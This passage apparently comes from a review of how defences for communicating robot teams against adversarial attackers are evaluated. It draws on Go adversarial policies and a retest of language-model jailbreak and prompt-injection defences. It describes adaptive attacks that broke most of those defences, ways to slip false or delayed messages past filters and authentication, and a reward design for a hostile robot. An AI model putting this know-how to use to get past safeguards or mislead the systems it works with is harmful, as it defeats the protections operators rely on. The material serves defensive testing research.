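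Researchers disagree about how much the attacker in a test should know. Xue and colleagues used a black-box attacker because they consider full access to the team's networks unrealistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) follow the custom in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, because they want to find out whether a defence works rather than how hard a particular attacker would find it to break. Testing both kinds of attacker also helps to show whether the search for attacks was good enough. A white-box attacker, which has full access, can do anything a black-box one can, so if it does less damage, its search has failed.

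The labels given to attackers also need checking. Ma and colleagues call the learned attacker in their DMAC tests "white-box" because it knows the victim's reward. The term usually means that the attacker has access to the victim's network, which would give it much more information.

Experiments by Standen and colleagues show why tests should vary the attack rate and the attacker's goal. On the small traffic task, attacks on one of the two communication systems worked only at the highest of three rates. In navigation, one of the three attacker goals worked as well as the other two only when the attacker also ranked the messages before choosing which to alter. Testing only one rate and one goal could have made these teams look safe.

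Because scores vary from run to run, taking the lowest average score among several attackers tends to exaggerate the damage. Testers can avoid this by choosing the most damaging attacker on one set of runs and measuring its effect on a fresh set. They should also report the team's performance with uncorrupted messages, because a team that ignores every message is immune to false ones but may do its job badly.

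### How a weak attacker makes a defence look strong

An attacker may be weak in a test because it trained against a different team. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) describes attackers that distort what agents observe. The researchers saved these attackers after 100,000 episodes of training alongside their own defended team, then used them against teams trained with three other methods. Each of those teams could have suffered more damage from an attacker trained against it.

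A few inexpensive checks can expose a weak attacker:

- Against an undefended team, the learned attacker should do more damage than random changes within the same budget.
- Doubling the attacker's training should make little further difference.
- A larger budget should never raise the team's return.

Another check applies to an interceptor with no limit on what it may change. Like the coin-tossing attacker in the bit game, it can make every message useless by sending random content, so no team can do better than the best team without communication. If that team's return is $J_0$, then

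$$\max_{\theta} \min_{\phi} J(\theta, \phi) \le J_0$$

In the bit game, $J_0$ is 0.7, the score from the listener's own sensor. If a defended team scores well above $J_0$ in its worst test against an unlimited interceptor, the attackers have missed a simple strategy. The check requires training only one more team, without messages, but well enough that its score is close to $J_0$. The check does not apply directly to a captured robot, because the honest teammates' messages still get through.

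### Which studies trained a new attacker against the finished defence?

The table compares how researchers tested the main defences. "Yes" in the fourth column means they trained an attacker, or ran a new search, against the final version of the defence.

| Study and defence | Attacker in training | Attacker in testing | Retrained against the final defence? | Agents | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
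| Blumenkamp and Prorok, re-adaptation | One self-interested robot that had stopped learning | The same robot | No | 6 or 16 | Simulation |
| Tu and colleagues, adversarial training for detection | Search against the current network | The same search on the final network | Yes | 2 to 7 | Simulation, partly built from real recordings |
| Xue and colleagues, single filter | One learned sender | The same sender, then a retrained one | Yes | 3 in the retraining test | Simulation |
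| Xue and colleagues, mixture of filters | A growing set of senders | Apparently senders from that set | Not reported | 3 to 20 | Simulation |
| Yuan and colleagues, MA3C | A varied population of 20 | 20 from a separate population | Not reported | 3 to 11 in StarCraft | Simulation |
| Ma and colleagues, DMAC | An adversary that blocks links | A learned message attacker and random messages | Unclear | 7 to 10 | Simulation |
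| Sun and colleagues, voting | None | Learned attackers | Yes | 9 or 10 in the main tasks | Simulation |
| Piazza and Behzadan, theory-of-mind rule | None | A robot that had learned to lie to an undefended team | No | 4 | Simulation |
| Parada and Angeloudis, TrustCommNet | None | Gradient search for harmful changes | Unclear | 8 at the intersection | Simulation |
| Li and colleagues, beliefs about teammates | One attacker learning alongside the team | New attackers that control actions, not messages | Yes | 2 to 4 | Simulation |

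Only four of the ten defences were clearly tested against an attacker fitted to their final version, and those four tests don't all address the same question. Tu and colleagues studied object detection rather than action. Sun and colleagues' voting method doesn't use adversarial training, and the attackers in Li and colleagues' tests sent no messages.

The single filter therefore provides the clearest test of adversarial training for robots that act on messages, and it lost much of its protection when the attacker trained again. The adversarially trained team that Sun and colleagues built for comparison also did poorly. MA3C and DMAC scored better, but in tests that were less demanding or that the papers don't fully describe. Comparing the published scores directly would therefore favour defences that faced easier attackers.

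### A Go program that kept losing to new attackers

Researchers have tested adversarial training much harder in the board game Go. KataGo, a leading open-source program, plays far better than any human. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers that beat it while losing to human amateurs. They trained against a frozen copy of KataGo with "gray-box" access, meaning they could query KataGo's network for its response to a position but could not see its weights. The most successful one got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect.

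In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions based on the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which the attacker and the program took turns training. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was the cause.

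The table shows how often attackers won. A Go program generally plays better when it examines more possible positions before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 512 positions. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a share of the program's.

| Program | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
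| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on more attack positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

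The last figure is so high because the transformer program trained only briefly. In every other case, the attacker used much less computing than the program it beat.

The "gift" attack exploited a different weakness, leading KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from taking one back. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and the new ring attack to its training, but Tseng and colleagues then found another ring attack that worked.

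The nine-round experiment most resembles the adversarial training of robot teams. In each round, 18% of the program's games were against the latest attacker and the rest were against itself. Its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, so it could usually beat the old attackers as well as the latest one, and it avoided the cycle seen in the bit game. But a new attacker could still find a variation on the ring that the program handled badly.

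The same experiment shows that testing with a single attacker can be badly misleading. When the program examined 4,096 positions per move, the newly trained attacker's win rate levelled off at 4%, but the attacker from the final round won 59% of its games against the same program at the same setting. The program had also seemed to resist its attacker in three earlier rounds, but the final attacker could beat the versions from all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

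The defence made the program weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66% of its games against the version that had gone through nine rounds, when both examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues also propose measuring robustness by how much computing a successful attack requires. For a robot team, this would be the least training that brings the return down to some level $q$:

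$$C_q(\hat\theta) = \min_{\phi} \{\, \text{training compute of } \phi \;:\; J(\hat\theta, \phi) \le q \,\}$$

Any successful attack gives an upper limit on the compute needed to defeat a defence, though another attack may need less. This measure would let researchers report that a defence made attacks take ten times as much compute, even if it didn't stop them. They would have to state the baseline, because the newly trained attacker used 5% of the defended program's total training compute but about a fifth of the compute that the nine rounds had added to the original program's training.

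A brief search for later tests of KataGo, from 2025 and 2026, turned up none.

### Defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences for language models. Some aim to stop jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce content its developers forbid. Others aim to stop prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. The original researchers had mostly tested the defences with fixed lists of known attacks or with general search methods not tailored to the defence.

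Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and used far more computing power. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers, including more than 500 people in an online competition. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. None of the 12 proved robust, including the three that had trained the model on examples of attacks.

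Whether people or automatic methods make better attackers depends on the type of input. Nasr and colleagues note that simple automatic methods break image-recognition defences far more effectively than people do, but skilled people still often beat automatic methods at attacking language models. Text is harder to search because a small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably.

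Most robot teams in this research exchange lists of numbers, which are also the kind of input that image recognition networks take, so gradient search should be a strong test when the attacker has access to the team's neural network. Reinforcement learning is a better way to find attacks when the messages are short strings of bits. Teams that communicate in ordinary language would also need to be tested by human attackers.

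### What carries over to robot teams

The need for a fresh, well-trained attacker applies fully to robot teams, because it follows from the definition of the worst case. The Go results also make it less likely that a robot team will learn a general defence from a modest number of attackers. As Tseng and colleagues point out, Go should be a favourable case for learning a defence. The program is far stronger than any human, its opponent can make only legal moves, and resisting attacks should not conflict with playing well. Robot teams usually lack at least the first advantage.

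The attackers' win rates in Go and the language-model tests do not carry over to robot teams. A Go attacker controls every move on its side, and the language-model attackers had great freedom over what they wrote, but a robot team's attacker may control only one sender in nine or alter only one message in five. Limiting the attacker enough can make a guarantee possible, as it does for the listener in the bit game and for the voting method of Sun and colleagues. An attack on a Go program or a language model is also scored as a success or a failure, whereas a robot team that acts on one false message may lose only a little of its return.

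Robots could also be safer because physical limits make it harder to attack them repeatedly. If an attacker needed 10,000 practice runs against the real team and each run lasted a minute, the practice would take about a week of continuous interference, which the operators would probably notice. An attacker against a language model can often make thousands of attempts in far less time.

Limiting the attacker's attempts doesn't protect the team if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Wu and colleagues trained their attacker from recordings, without interfering with the team. An attacker who captures a robot also gets its policy, which is every robot's policy if the team shares one, and can build a simulator to practise against it. The limit therefore protects the team only if designers can keep both the policies and the recorded messages secret.

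### A robot swarm misled without messages

Learned attacks can work on physical robots, as the Robotarium experiment showed for messages. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) misled a larger group through the movement alone of one hostile robot in it. That robot could not tamper with the others' observations or access their policies. It had access to the full state of the environment during training, but only to its own observations once deployed.

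The attacker first needs a measure of its influence on the others. A common choice is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the attacker's action $a^{adv}$ reduces uncertainty about a victim's next action $a^{vic}$:

$$I(a^{adv}; a^{vic}) = H(a^{vic}) - H(a^{vic} \mid a^{adv})$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty, given the current state and what the other robots are doing. An attacker can raise this quantity without influencing anyone, simply by choosing actions that match what the victims were going to do anyway. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the second term, which rewards such imitation. They replaced the first with a measure $I_t$ of how close the victims' predicted actions come to actions that would hurt the team. A second learning agent chooses those harmful target actions during training. The attacker's reward at each step is then

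$$r_t^{AMI} = r_t^{adv} + \lambda I_t$$

where $r_t^{adv}$ is its reward for harming the team and $\lambda$ sets the weight of influence.

Li and colleagues tested their attack on ten small e-puck2 robots in an indoor arena. The robots start scattered and have to gather, while the attacker's reward rises with the distances between robots. The robots and the attacker were trained in simulation, then transferred to the real arena without further training. Over ten runs per attack method, the new attack did significantly more damage than all four rival methods. Under the rival attacks, the attacker moved away while the other robots gathered as usual, but under the new attack, one robot left the group to join the attacker.

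The experiment shows that an attack learned in simulation can stay effective on real robots, and that the strongest attack in the simulator was also the strongest in the arena. It didn't test whether a defence would also carry over to real robots, because the robots had only ordinary cooperative training. Authentication or a message filter wouldn't have helped either, since the attacker sent no false messages.

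Researchers have also started to study message attacks on robots controlled by language models. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) covers scenarios such as six four-legged robots and three small drones patrolling a warehouse together. Its main experiments use a detailed simulator that sends commands through the same kind of interface as real robots. Its physical experiments connect to the control software of the robot maker Unitree. The teams in the audit table, by contrast, learned to coordinate through reinforcement learning.

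A brief search found no experiment in which a team of physical robots trained against message attackers then faced a message attack. The search was too limited to show that none exists.

### Delay, lost messages and sensor noise

Real robots have to cope with radio delays, lost messages and noisy sensors even when nobody attacks them. Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that tolerating these faults does not prepare a team for a strategic attacker. An attacker can coordinate small changes and time them for when the robots are handing over tasks or replanning, so the errors may not average out as designers often expect. Their position paper reports no experiments, but a simple calculation supports the argument.

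Suppose nine robots report a target's position along a line, each with a typical error of 5 cm. If the errors are independent, the average of the reports has a typical error of 1.7 cm. The receiver filters out any report more than 15 cm from where it expects the target to be. If an interceptor shifts every report by 10 cm in the same direction, about 84% still pass the filter, assuming the receiver's expectation is accurate and the errors follow a bell curve. The average of the accepted reports is then off by more than 8 cm, and adding more robots doesn't reduce this error.

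A tighter filter would stop more of these reports but reject more honest ones. Even the 15 cm limit would reject about one honest report in 370. If each of the nine robots sends every teammate ten messages a second, the team exchanges 720 messages and has about two false alarms every second. A filter that looks precise in a short simulation could therefore constantly interrupt a real mission.

Lost messages can undermine a certified defence. In the earlier example with eight messages, two of them hostile, 15 of the 28 pairs are clean. If one honest message goes missing, only 10 of the remaining 21 pairs are clean, and the guarantee no longer holds for that step. If each message has a 5% chance of being lost, at least one of the six honest ones will be missing about 26% of the time. The robot could switch to voting over single messages, but an attacker who can also jam honest messages could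 force this switch at will.

Message authentication alone does not prevent an attacker from delaying messages. An interceptor can hold back a genuine message for two seconds and then deliver it unchanged. The authentication code is still valid, and a message counter shows nothing wrong if the messages arrive in order. If the target moves at half a metre per second, its reported position is then off by a metre. Robots can detect the delay by including the sending time in each authenticated message, provided that their clocks agree.

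Delay can also make an honest robot look suspicious. If its report arrives late, a receiver using the theory-of-mind rule may compare the report with a move the sender made after seeing something new. Designers can include such delays in the simulator so that the team learns to tolerate them, but an attacker's false reports can then differ from the sender's moves by the same amount without looking suspicious.

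### The cost of practising attacks on real robots

Adversarial training needs far more practice than a physical team can easily provide. At one minute each, the 100,000 episodes used to train the saved attackers in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* would take 69 days without a break. That excludes charging, repairs and returning the robots to their starting positions. A sound test would multiply that time, because each new attacker needs its own training. Some successful attacks would also cause collisions, which operators would have to prevent or pay for.

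Li and colleagues avoided this by training in simulation and using the real robots only for the final test. This approach is riskier for testing a defence, because an attacker fitted to the simulator may be less effective on real robots, which would make the defence look better than it is.

Researchers could use recordings to adapt attackers to real delays and sensor errors with relatively few physical runs. They would first train several attackers in simulation, run the most damaging ones against the frozen team on hardware, and record what every robot observes, sends and does. They would then train the attackers further on those recordings, much as Wu and colleagues did, before returning to the real robots.

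The final test still needs enough runs to detect occasional failures. If a defended team succeeds in all ten attacked runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With only three runs and no failures, the rate could be as high as 63%, and even with 30 it could still be 9%.
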